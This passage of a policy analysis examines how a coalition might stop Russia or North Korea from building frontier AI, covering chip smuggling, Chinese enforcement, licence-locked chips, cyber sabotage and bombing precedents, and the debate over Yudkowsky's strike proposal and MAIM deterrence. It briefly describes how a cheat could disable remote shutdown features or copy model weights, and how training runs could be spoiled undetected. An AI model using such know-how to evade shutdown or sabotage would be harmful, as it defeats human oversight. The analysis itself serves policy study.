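Chips are harder to stop than these cargoes. A Scud missile is 11 metres long and plainly a weapon, while an AI server looks like any other server and has many lawful uses, so a customs officer would need to know the real buyer. Racks for 26,000 H100e would fit in three large cargo planes, or the chips could travel as single cards. Sixteen H100 cards weigh about 19 kg, less than many airlines allow in one suitcase. Because these cards are slower than the server version, the 16 would provide about 12 H100e, but that is three-quarters of the largest cluster MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored.

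Random searches might find a larger shipment. If servers filled 40 containers and officers opened 2 per cent of all containers, they would have a 55 per cent chance of opening at least one of the 40. They would still have to recognise what they had found and trace the other containers. Most of the seizures in the table depended on intelligence about a particular cargo, and a coalition would need such intelligence too.

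Better shipping records could help supply it. Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, plans a system to verify the origin of chip and AI equipment shipments and speed them through customs. The State Department will test it first with Panama's ports and customs service, according to Tanner and colleagues. If most lawful shipments were verified this way, customs officers could concentrate on the rest. The system would not catch a front company that had obtained valid papers.

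American naval interdiction also cannot stop goods that travel by land. China's border with Russia is more than 4,000 km long, and its border with North Korea is about 1,400 km. Chinese customs officers can stop lorries and trains at both.

### Would China enforce the limits?

China has enforced sanctions on North Korea when it chose to. It voted for every major UN sanctions resolution from 2006 to 2017, and its recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost 90 per cent in 2018, after the toughest of them. Enforcement then weakened. UN experts reported ships carrying North Korean coal into Chinese waters, and many North Korean workers stayed in China after the UN's deadline for sending them home. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions after North Korea tested long-range missiles.

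The long-standing explanation for Beijing's caution is that it dislikes North Korea's weapons but fears the government's collapse more, because that could send refugees across the border and bring American troops closer to China. Losing Chinese oil and food could bring the government down, but limits on AI chips would not carry the same risk, because North Korea already survives without a large cluster.

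Chip limits would also reduce China's trade with Russia only slightly. At $35,000 each, 26,000 H100e would sell for about $910 million, less than 1 per cent of China's exports to Russia in 2024. China could refuse to sell the chips and still sell cars, machinery and phones. It would not have to join the Western sanctions, which it opposes, and could present the limits as part of its own agreement with the United States.

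Whether China would want to stop Russia from building frontier AI would depend on how it saw the technology. If it believed that superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, it would have the same reason as the United States to stop Russia. If it saw AI mainly as a source of power, it might value a well-armed Russia as a partner against the West, or keep the option of supplying Russia in case the deal with Washington failed. MIRI's council could not punish China for lax enforcement because China would have a veto, so the United States would have to put pressure on China directly or threaten to leave the agreement.

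The Soviet Union once faced a similar choice with China. In 1959 it refused to deliver the sample atomic bomb it had promised, and in 1960 it withdrew its technical advisers. But China had already received designs, equipment and training, and it tested its own bomb in 1964. If China cut Russia off from chips only after years of sales, Russia would likewise keep the chips it had already bought.

### Rival groupings in 2026

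The United States and China are building separate groupings for AI, and neither is meant to limit it. The US-led grouping, Pax Silica, gained ten members at its June 2026 summit and now has 24, including the EU and the Netherlands. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement at the summit that favours growth in AI.

China's answer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, a Reuters report by Bu, Chen and Chen (2026), lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founding members that signed on 16 July. Russia's digital development minister, Maksut Shadayev, signed for Russia, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ*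 (2026).

The new organisation offers cooperation and asks for very little in return. Fortune (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, and 30 countries access to a Chinese weather-warning system. These benefits are far smaller than Plan A's, but a government can have them without admitting inspectors or giving up its chips. If a coalition asked Russia to accept strict limits, Russia could point to this organisation, of which it is already a founding member.

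China could also use the organisation to help a coalition, by asking members to register large clusters or regulate chip resales. Russia might accept such a rule from China even if it would reject the same rule from the United States. But China describes American controls on chips and models as an attempt to preserve technological hegemony, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, so it would have to explain to the other members why it now supported similar controls.

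The two groups overlap. Kazakhstan signed both agreements within a month. Since Kazakhstan is in a customs union with Russia, a coalition might gain more by paying it for better border checks than by forcing it to choose a side.

### Do the rules favour the countries already ahead?

Many governments would see a coalition led by the United States and China, which already have most of the world's AI compute, as a way for the two to keep their lead. Xi has spoken of preventing "historical injustice in AI".

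The Non-Proliferation Treaty drew the same complaint. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids everyone else to acquire them, a bargain that *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, describes in similar terms. In return, the five promised to pursue disarmament, but they still have thousands of warheads, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in 2026. India stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because it found the bargain unfair.

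MIRI's draft is fairer in one way, because the United States and China would have to stop advancing too. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among its drawbacks. But countries could keep using existing models judged safe, so American companies could keep selling models trained with a thousand times as much computation as the rules would allow for any new model. A country without such a model could not build one and would have to buy access.

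Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that this kind of dependence would expose other countries' economies and politics to decisions made elsewhere. It argues that middle powers need enough capacity and bargaining power of their own to avoid subordination. Access to a coalition's supervised chips would give them capacity but little bargaining power if the United States and China could cut off that access.

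The two versions of MIRI's agreement also treat other countries differently. The earlier version gives the council 15 seats, including one for each permanent member of the Security Council, so Russia would have a vote but no veto. It allows changes to the main text only if no member objects. In the later version, the United States and China start as the only council members and can amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. They could add other members, but Russia would have to sign before knowing whether it would get a seat.

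A coalition could make its promises more reliable without giving every member a veto. The IAEA keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supplier cuts them off for political reasons. A coalition could similarly set aside supervised compute, under an agency required to grant access to any member obeying the rules. That would help a country such as Brazil or Indonesia, which fears arbitrary exclusion. It would do less for Russia, which wants an equal say, or for North Korea, which trusts nobody else to guarantee its survival.

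## Could disabling, sabotage or bombing stop a forbidden project?

If a state refused every offer and obtained chips despite sanctions, a coalition could try to stop the project by shutting down the chips, interfering with their software or bombing the data centre. Any of these could delay the project, and the length of the delay would depend mainly on how fast the state could replace what it had lost.

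### Chips that need permission to run

Remote disabling is the least violent option. In 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND described a chip that runs only with a licence. The manufacturer builds in a key that the chip uses to check the licence's digital signature. A regulator signs each licence, which names the chip and allows it a fixed amount of time or computation. When that runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner supplies a new licence. The owner could bring the licence on a memory stick, so the chip would not need an internet connection.

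A chip that needs a licence stops when no renewal arrives, so its owner could not keep it running by blocking a shutdown order. The coalition also would not have to find the chip, a great advantage in a country that admits no inspectors. But a front company could ask for renewals and forward them to Russia, so the regulator would have to check where the chips were before renewing.

The length of the licence matters too. A cluster of 26,000 H100e with a fresh 90-day licence could do about a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra before the licence ran out. With a one-day licence, it could still do more than twice what MIRI's draft agreement allows in a training run. Licences that lasted weeks would interrupt an attempt to train a frontier model, but a strict halt would need licences of only hours.

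No company publicly sells an AI chip that needs a government's permission to keep running. Nvidia's software for dividing one chip among several users comes close, because it slows down if it cannot renew its licence, but an AI cluster can do without it. In 2024 ASML reportedly assured Dutch officials that it could remotely disable its lithography machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

Remote locks have already disabled equipment that an army stole. In 2022 Russian troops took about $5 million worth of farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol and sent some of it to Chechnya, where it would not start because someone had locked it remotely. The thieves reportedly looked for experts who could get round the lock, and they could still have sold the machines for parts.

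*AI 2040* proposes remote disabling for the leading powers themselves. Its Plan A includes Mutually Assured Compute Destruction (MACD), under which each side can destroy the other's data centres if the deal is broken. In the version that Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and their chips need encrypted "continue" messages from China. China's data centres are in Canada and need such messages from the United States.

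Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that this would work quickly enough. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much compute as in 2030, so a burst of AI self-improvement that would once have taken a year might take a couple of weeks. A cheat could also secretly disable the shutdown feature, or copy its model weights elsewhere before the other side reacted. A response that took several days might come too late.

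MACD would not cover Russia or North Korea if they stayed out, since neither would put its data centres within a rival's reach. Licensing would affect them only through chips smuggled from members and made after the licensing feature existed. The world already had about 20 million H100e in May 2026, and a project of 26,000 would need 0.13 per cent of them. Manufacturers might be able to add a licence check to some older chips through a software update, but a smuggler would not install it.

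Old chips wear out. If a quarter of them failed each year, a cluster of 26,000 would shrink to about 6,200 in five years. Huawei's chips are a separate problem, because China would have to build in the disabling feature and would probably insist on holding the keys.

A state that held the chips could also try to break the lock, and could give a government laboratory years to do it. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could license smuggled chips. The system would also create a new danger for lawful owners, because anyone who could block renewals could shut down their data centres.

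### Sabotage at Natanz

Cyber sabotage can reach machines that have no such feature. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software that most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel. In 2009 and 2010 it damaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

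How long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program is disputed. Officials in the Obama administration estimated 18 months to two years, according to David Sanger of the *New York Times*. But Iran produced more low-enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that Stuxnet had, if anything, helped Iran by leading it to fix weaknesses it might otherwise have missed. The official estimate may still be right if Iran would have expanded enrichment much faster without the attack, but nobody can observe that.

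Saboteurs later used explosives at the same site. In July 2020 a blast wrecked a building where Iran assembled centrifuges, and Iran responded by announcing a new centrifuge hall inside a nearby mountain. Another blast in April 2021 cut power to the underground halls, and intelligence officials told the *New York Times* that restoring production would take at least nine months. Within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, its highest level yet and closer to the 90 per cent normally used in weapons.

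An AI project would recover from some kinds of cyberattack faster than an enrichment plant would. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training because hardware fails often. If an attacker wiped the cluster's computers, the developers could reload the last copy and lose only the work done since. In August 2012 an attack erased data on about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, which restored its main internal network services in 11 days.

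Secretly spoiling the training would cause a longer delay, because the saved copies would be spoiled too. If the developers took three months to notice, they would lose those three months plus the time it took to find the cause. They might also stop trusting their equipment. But developers test their models throughout training, so the damage would have to be large enough to matter but small enough to escape the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues describe sabotaging an AI project as relatively easy, and list preparing cyberattacks on data centres among the simpler technical problems. A capable intelligence agency may well find it easy to get in, but judging by Natanz, the resulting delay is much harder to predict.

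### The reactors in Iraq and Syria

Israel has twice bombed a nuclear reactor before it started up. These were preventive strikes, which aim to remove a danger expected later rather than stop an imminent attack.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Iraq never rebuilt it and still had no bomb when the Gulf War began almost ten years later. Supporters of the raid say it kept Iraq from building a plutonium bomb.

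The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a different conclusion in 2011 after studying Iraqi sources. Osirak was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have watched it. Before the raid, Iraq's leaders were interested in a bomb but had no organised programme to build one. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret programme that enriched uranium at hidden sites. Dan Reiter, also a political scientist, reported that Iraq's nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

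Saddam might have ordered such a programme anyway, and enrichment proved slow and expensive, so the raid may have gained some time. But it also left Iraq's enemies knowing much less about what Iraq was doing. When the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. UN inspectors later found more than 20, and dismantled most of what the bombing had missed.

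The strike on Syria was more successful. On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, that North Korea had helped to build. American intelligence officials said the reactor had been nearly ready to operate. Syria cleared the ruins within weeks, denied that the building had been a reactor, and has not rebuilt it since.

Syria had depended on a foreign supplier for the design and much of the equipment, and it had no large nuclear industry. From 2011 it was also fighting a civil war, so the bombing does not fully explain why Syria did not rebuild. Iraq had more money and thousands of its own engineers who could work on another method.

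### Iran since June 2025

Iran had a much larger programme than either, and more than one known enrichment site. Israel began bombing it on 13 June 2025. On 21 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan, using its largest conventional bomb against Fordow, which is deep underground. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Officials then gave very different estimates of the damage. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collects most of them, and the last row of the table comes from the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*.

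| Who made the estimate | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked report | June 2025 | Programme set back "maybe a few months" |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence | June 2025 | Years to rebuild the three sites |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | Weapons capability set back "by many years" |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | June 2025 | Enrichment could resume in months |
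| Pentagon | July 2025 | Programme set back one to two years |
| US intelligence agencies, according to unnamed sources | May 2026 | 9 to 12 months to build a bomb, up from 3 to 6 before the strikes |

These estimates measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Iran could take years to rebuild Fordow and still enrich some uranium within months at another site. The last estimate is the most useful for judging a strike because it covers the whole path to a weapon. It implies that a large air campaign against known targets gained about six months. The estimate measures how long Iran would need after deciding to build a bomb, so it isn't shown to be too low just because Iran hasn't built one since.

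The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) found that the attacks had destroyed or disabled all of Iran's almost 22,000 installed centrifuges. But Iran had already made the material that takes longest to produce. Before the attacks it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA has been unable to check that stockpile since the attacks.

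The United States and Israel attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026. After two months of that war, American intelligence agencies had not changed their estimate, partly because the new strikes concentrated on conventional forces and few nuclear targets remained that bombs could reach. The Institute for Science and International Security, however, judged that the attacks had seriously set back Iran's ability to turn uranium into a weapon by wrecking facilities and killing key staff (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*). David Albright, the institute's head, told Reuters that knowledge "can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". Both assessments could be right if Iran kept its uranium but lost many of the people who knew how to make a weapon from it.

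By the autumn of 2026 Iran seemed to be digging new sites instead of repairing old ones. Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that the IAEA had seen no attempt to rebuild any damaged facility since June 2025 (Free Press Journal, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026). But *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction in 2026 than in any earlier year at Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. Israel and the United States believe Iran moved thousands of centrifuges there after the 2025 strikes (Croucher, *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, 2026). These may have been in storage, and so missing from the count of installed centrifuges.

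Some estimates put the main halls at Iran's Pickaxe Mountain about 100 metres underground, where even the largest American conventional bomb might not destroy them. *What a US nuclear strike on Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain could look like* (Cook, 2026) reports that the United States did not strike the site in either campaign.

The attacks also ended most inspection. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. A coalition would lose the most inspection access by attacking a state that had recently withdrawn and still let some inspectors in, whereas Russia and North Korea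 would not be letting any in.

### How a data centre differs from a nuclear site

Data centres are easier to damage than Fordow. Most are ordinary buildings designed to survive fires and power cuts, with cooling equipment and generators outside. They contain no radioactive material, so an attacker could strike after a site started up without contaminating the area. To avoid contamination, Israel struck the reactors at Osirak and al-Kibar before they started up.

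A state could put its chips underground, though. The Lefdal Mine data centre in Norway occupies an old mine and uses water from a fjord for cooling. A cluster of 26,000 H100e would fit in a small part of such a mine. It would still need power and a way to shed heat, so some equipment would remain exposed. Losing that equipment would stop the cluster but leave the chips intact.

Diesel generators could replace a damaged power connection for a while. A 40 MW site would burn about 240,000 litres a day, or 550,000 barrels a year. UN sanctions allow North Korea to import only 500,000 barrels of refined oil a year for the whole country, but Russia could easily supply the fuel.

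A data centre is also much faster to replace than a reactor, provided the owner can get chips. Osirak was still not running more than five years after France agreed to supply it. In 2024 xAI installed the first 100,000 chips of Colossus in about four months, inside a disused factory. But fast construction would help a state little if it had spent years smuggling in its chips and had to replace them.

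The model is the hardest thing to destroy, since a copy of its weights fits on one portable drive. The files a developer needs to resume an unfinished training run are several times larger but still easy to carry. If an attack destroyed a cluster seven months into a 14-month run, developers with a recent copy of these files elsewhere would lose the chips but keep their progress. They could finish the run in another seven months once they had a similar cluster.

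Once the model is trained, bombing the cluster would do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because a server or two can run a copy of the model. An attack could still limit how many copies the state could run at once, which would matter if it wanted thousands to do AI research.

Iran's enriched uranium is the closest nuclear equivalent to a finished model, because it keeps its value after the plant that made it is destroyed. But a state could hide copies of a model in every embassy it has, whereas Iran cannot copy its uranium and has to guard the one stockpile.

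### Spreading the chips out

A state that expected an attack could divide its cluster among several sites. If it used ten equal sites and the attacker had an 80 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, the attacker would have only an 11 per cent chance of destroying all ten, but would destroy eight on average.

Knocking out eight of ten sites would be a good result against the training of large models, because the state would have only a fifth of its compute left. If it could not replace the chips, the formula for how long denying chips delays a state gives a delay of about a year and a half if training became three times as efficient each year, or four years if it became 1.5 times as efficient. Training across separate sites is also slower, so dispersal would slow the state even if nobody attacked. With enriched uranium, by contrast, a single surviving site could hold enough for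 a bomb.

Bombing would have to be almost perfect to enforce a halt as strict as the one in MIRI's draft agreement. If an attack destroyed 99 per cent of a 26,000-chip cluster, the remaining 260 H100e could still reach the agreement's training limit in about 45 days. Under a plan like *AI 2040*, an attack could leave a good many chips intact and still succeed.

The state might also have no cluster at home to bomb, because it rents one in a third country. The provider could cut off the state's access, so bombing would be relevant only if the host government protected the project. Bombing would also hit other customers who shared the building.

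### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, Iran showed what can happen to those customers. In retaliation for American and Israeli attacks, its drones hit two data centres that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, runs in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) quotes the company as reporting structural damage and disrupted power. Water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

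AWS groups its data centres into zones that back one another up. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, Iran's strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain, so the usual plans for recovering from a local failure did not work. An early report, 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, counted about 60 affected services. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes how banks and payment companies also lost service.

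Amazon expected recovery to be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage involved", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). By late on 3 March, Amazon had reported some progress in the UAE. Reports from that first week show an outage of days, but not whether full repairs took weeks or many months.

The strikes are good evidence that a few drones can put a large commercial data centre out of action, even in a country with modern air defences. They are weaker evidence that an attack could stop an AI project. These sites ran banking apps and websites that had to work around the clock, whereas a training run can pause for a month and lose only that month. Customers with backups in another region could also restart there, and a state with a second cluster could do the same.

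Amazon can also buy new servers, whereas Yandex cannot lawfully replace any Nvidia chips it lost in the Ukrainian strikes of October 2026. The same damage to a building can therefore cause a much longer delay in a country under an effective embargo.

### How long would the delay last?

The supply of new chips probably matters more than the choice of weapon. Suppose an attack destroyed all 26,000 H100e in a cluster, and the state could smuggle in 13,000 a year. Replacing them all would take two years, but the state would recover its lost capability sooner because training methods would improve in the meantime. Recovery would take about ten months if training became three times as efficient each year, or about 15 months if it became 1.5 times as efficient.

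If the attack spared a tenth of the state's chips and the state could get no new ones, the delay would be 2.1 years at the faster rate and 5.7 years at the slower one. The table applies these estimates and the past cases to different kinds of attack.

| What the attack does | What the state still has | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys nine-tenths of the chips during training | No way to get more chips | About 2 to 6 years |
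| Destroys all the chips during training | Smugglers who can replace half of them each year | About 10 to 15 months |
| Damages power and cooling | Working chips and spare equipment | Weeks to months |
| Erases data or spoils a training run | Working chips and an older copy of the model | Days to months |
| Destroys the cluster after training | A copy of the weights and a few servers | None for misuse; months or years for building a better model |
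| Destroys one site | A second cluster of similar size that nobody has found | Little or none |

The longer delays assume that the state does not respond as Iraq did after 1981, by trying harder. After an attack, a government that had treated AI as one project among many might give it far more money and its best engineers. It would probably also choose smaller or deeper sites, which would make a second attack less effective.

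A coalition could use the delay to close the smuggling routes that had supplied the first cluster. Preventing a rebuild would be easier against a state without chip factories. Forethought points out that if a country with its own chip industry broke the deal, the other side would have to destroy that country's factories as well as its data centres to stop it from quickly rebuilding. China has such factories, but Russia and North Korea do not.

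North Korea is therefore closer to Syria's position in 2007 than to Iran's in 2025. It would need foreign chips and probably foreign engineers, and if China blocked both, losing one cluster could set it back years. But North Korea has long built military sites underground, so the coalition might not be able to destroy the cluster. Russia has more companies, engineers and trade routes to help it rebuild. Yandex's recovery from the damage will provide the first real evidence of how fast Russia can do this.

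## Should a coalition threaten to strike a nuclear-armed state that refuses?

Israel and the United States bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran without risking nuclear retaliation. Russia has more than 4,000 nuclear warheads and North Korea about 50, so an attack on a data centre in either country could start a far deadlier war. Some people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone think a coalition should accept that risk and, before any such data centre exists, announce that it would attack one.

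### Yudkowsky's proposal

The best-known version of this argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *Time* in March 2023. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called on governments to shut down all large AI clusters and training runs, including those of their own armed forces. He wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that they should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the ban.

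Yudkowsky was writing about governments enforcing an international agreement. He did not ask individuals to attack anyone, though some readers read him as calling for private violence against AI companies. A government airstrike is still violence, and against a nuclear-armed country it would be an act of war.

Yudkowsky did not propose using nuclear weapons on a data centre, and he later wrote that he still supported the taboo against using them first. Coalition members would attack with conventional weapons and accept some risk that the other country would respond with nuclear ones. The headline of Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reflects another common reading of his proposal. That reading has some basis, because *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* ranks preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

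In the same clarification he considered what would happen if Russia stayed out. He argued that the United States, Britain and China would not let Russia build a large cluster if they believed it might kill their whole populations, even if Russia was certain to retaliate with nuclear weapons. He thought a plan could never work if it needed every country to sign, but might if it needed only a few determined allies.

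Yudkowsky wanted the allies to announce all this well in advance, so that Russia would not build a cluster expecting them to back down. He blamed both world wars on countries' failure to make clear what they would fight over. But announcing a threat does not ensure that the other side will believe it. His explanation fits 1914, when Germany could not tell whether Britain would fight, better than 1939. Britain publicly guaranteed Poland's independence in March 1939, and Germany invaded five months later.

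He also conceded that most arms treaties bind only the states that sign them, and that attacking a state outside a treaty would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. Historians dispute whether that raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

A closer parallel is the strike on China's nuclear programme that the United States considered in the 1960s but never carried out. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the programme or accept American action against it. Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. The two strongest powers both disliked the prospect of a Chinese bomb, but they did not agree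 to use force even while China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### When would the argument hold?

Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on four premises: the project would probably kill everyone, the coalition can find it, a strike would stop it, and the risk of nuclear war is small enough by comparison. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, which gives its author's personal view, identifies the second and third as the key assumptions.

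A simple calculation shows how the premises fit together. Let P be the chance that the project would kill everyone if nobody stopped it, D the chance that the coalition has found the right site, and S the chance that hitting the site removes the danger. Let W be the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war. If N people are alive and such a war would kill L of them, a strike lowers the expected number of deaths when

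P × D × S × N > W × L.

The numbers in the following example are illustrative, because nobody has measured these probabilities. N is 8.2 billion. L is 5 billion, because Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. If a strike has a 5 per cent chance of starting that war, the expected death toll is 250 million. The last column gives the value of W at which the strike would do as much harm as good.

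| Illustrative case | P | D | S | Expected deaths averted | Break-even risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction likely, strike fairly effective | 60% | 80% | 50% | 1.97 billion | 39% |
| Strike usually brings only a short delay | 60% | 80% | 10% | 394 million | 8% |
| Short delay and poor intelligence | 60% | 20% | 10% | 98 million | 2% |
| Extinction unlikely | 5% | 80% | 50% | 164 million | 3% |
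| Middling values throughout | 20% | 50% | 30% | 246 million | 5% |

If a strike carries a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war, it is worth it in the first two cases and harmful in the next two. In the last case, the expected benefit and harm are almost exactly equal, although none of the three probabilities is very low. The probabilities multiply, so moderate doubt about each premise weakens the argument as much as strong doubt about one.

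One reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought the dispute was really about P, and wrote that nearly everyone would reject Yudkowsky's proposals at a risk of 1 per cent and support them at 50 per cent or more. The reader is right about the low end, since if P is 1 per cent and the other values are those of the first case, a strike is worthwhile only if the risk of nuclear war is below 0.7 per cent. The claim about the high end is less convincing, because a strike is still not worthwhile in the third case, where P is 60 per cent.

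P also has to be the risk from the particular project. Someone may put the chance that AI kills everyone this century at 10 per cent and still think that one Russian cluster of 26,000 chips has far less than a 1 per cent chance of doing so. The strike would also have to remove that risk. If another country was about to build the same thing anyway, destroying the Russian cluster would save few lives.

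*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models attacks on American and Chinese computing power and finds that even very large ones would probably delay an AI project by one to five years rather than stop it. In the last year before superintelligence, no attack in the model causes a delay of more than three years. The delays are limited because the country under attack keeps adding new chips, and its government can give the surviving ones to the leading laboratory. In one scenario, concentrating the chips this way nearly cancels the effect of the strike.

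Russia and North Korea could not replace their chips nearly as fast, so a strike might delay them longer, but it would still only delay them. S is therefore the chance that the danger passes before the project recovers, perhaps because researchers learn to make superintelligence safe or the government changes its policy.

If Russia were certain to respond with full-scale nuclear war, as in an extreme version of Yudkowsky's example, W would be 1, and a strike would lower expected deaths only if P × D × S was above 61 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks P is close to 1 for a sufficiently powerful AI built under present conditions. But if the intelligence and the strike each had a 75 per cent chance of success, the product would be at most 56 per cent, and the strike would not lower expected deaths.

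Human extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, whereas a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so a person who gives great weight to future people will accept a higher risk of war to prevent extinction. But the survivors of a nuclear war could still build superintelligence later, and their governments would probably trust one another even less.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

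*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from rivalry between great powers. If only one state had superintelligence, it might develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents, or lose control of the AI. Either outcome would endanger its rivals, so they would sabotage the project first. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state knows this and holds back from an open bid for dominance.

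The paper describes a ladder of increasingly severe actions. A state begins by spying on a rival's AI project, and can then sabotage it covertly, for example by using an insider to spoil a training run. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies come next, followed by physical attacks. In the worst case, the conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder actions gives the rival a chance to stop before physical attacks begin.

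MAIM is partly a claim about the present. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that rivals can already attack the largest AI projects with spies, hackers and missiles, and have reason to do so. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that the MAIM paper does not clearly distinguish what states will do from what they should do. A defender of the paper replied in a comment on their article that the projects' vulnerability is a fact, and that states should choose to preserve it as technology changes.

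Data centres are vulnerable to attack, but states have not yet behaved as the theory predicts. No government is publicly known to have attacked a frontier AI project to stop it from reaching superintelligence. Iran hit Amazon's data centres, and Ukraine hit Yandex's, in wars that began for other reasons.

Hendrycks and his co-authors intended MAIM mainly for great powers. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a March 2025 post, Hendrycks explained that great powers can deter one another, but that nobody can reliably deter terrorists and other non-state groups. For these groups and for rogue states, the strategy therefore relies first on export controls and chip tracking. A North Korean project would face sabotage only after those measures had failed.

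Russia is a major nuclear power but a minor AI power, which makes it more likely to sabotage other countries' AI projects than to have its own sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. They add that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

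This is a serious problem for a coalition that keeps developing AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the gap between countries' capabilities matters more than when one of them crosses some threshold. Under *AI 2040*, the gap between Russia and the coalition would grow every year, so by the coalition's own reasoning Russia could claim a right to sabotage the coalition's data centres. MIRI's halt would threaten Russia less, because the coalition's members would also have to stop developing AI.

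### What would count as crossing the line?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND wrote one of the main critiques of MAIM, and Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that no obvious threshold separates a project that a rival should tolerate from one that it should attack.

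A nuclear attack crosses a clear threshold when missiles are launched, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney compare this to slicing a salami, because a country can advance a little at a time without any single step seeming worth a war. A rival that waits for a clear sign may wait too long, but if it acts on an unclear one, it may bomb a harmless project.

Even a large and visible data centre reveals little about how capable its models are. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this its main objection to MAIM. The RAND authors fear that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

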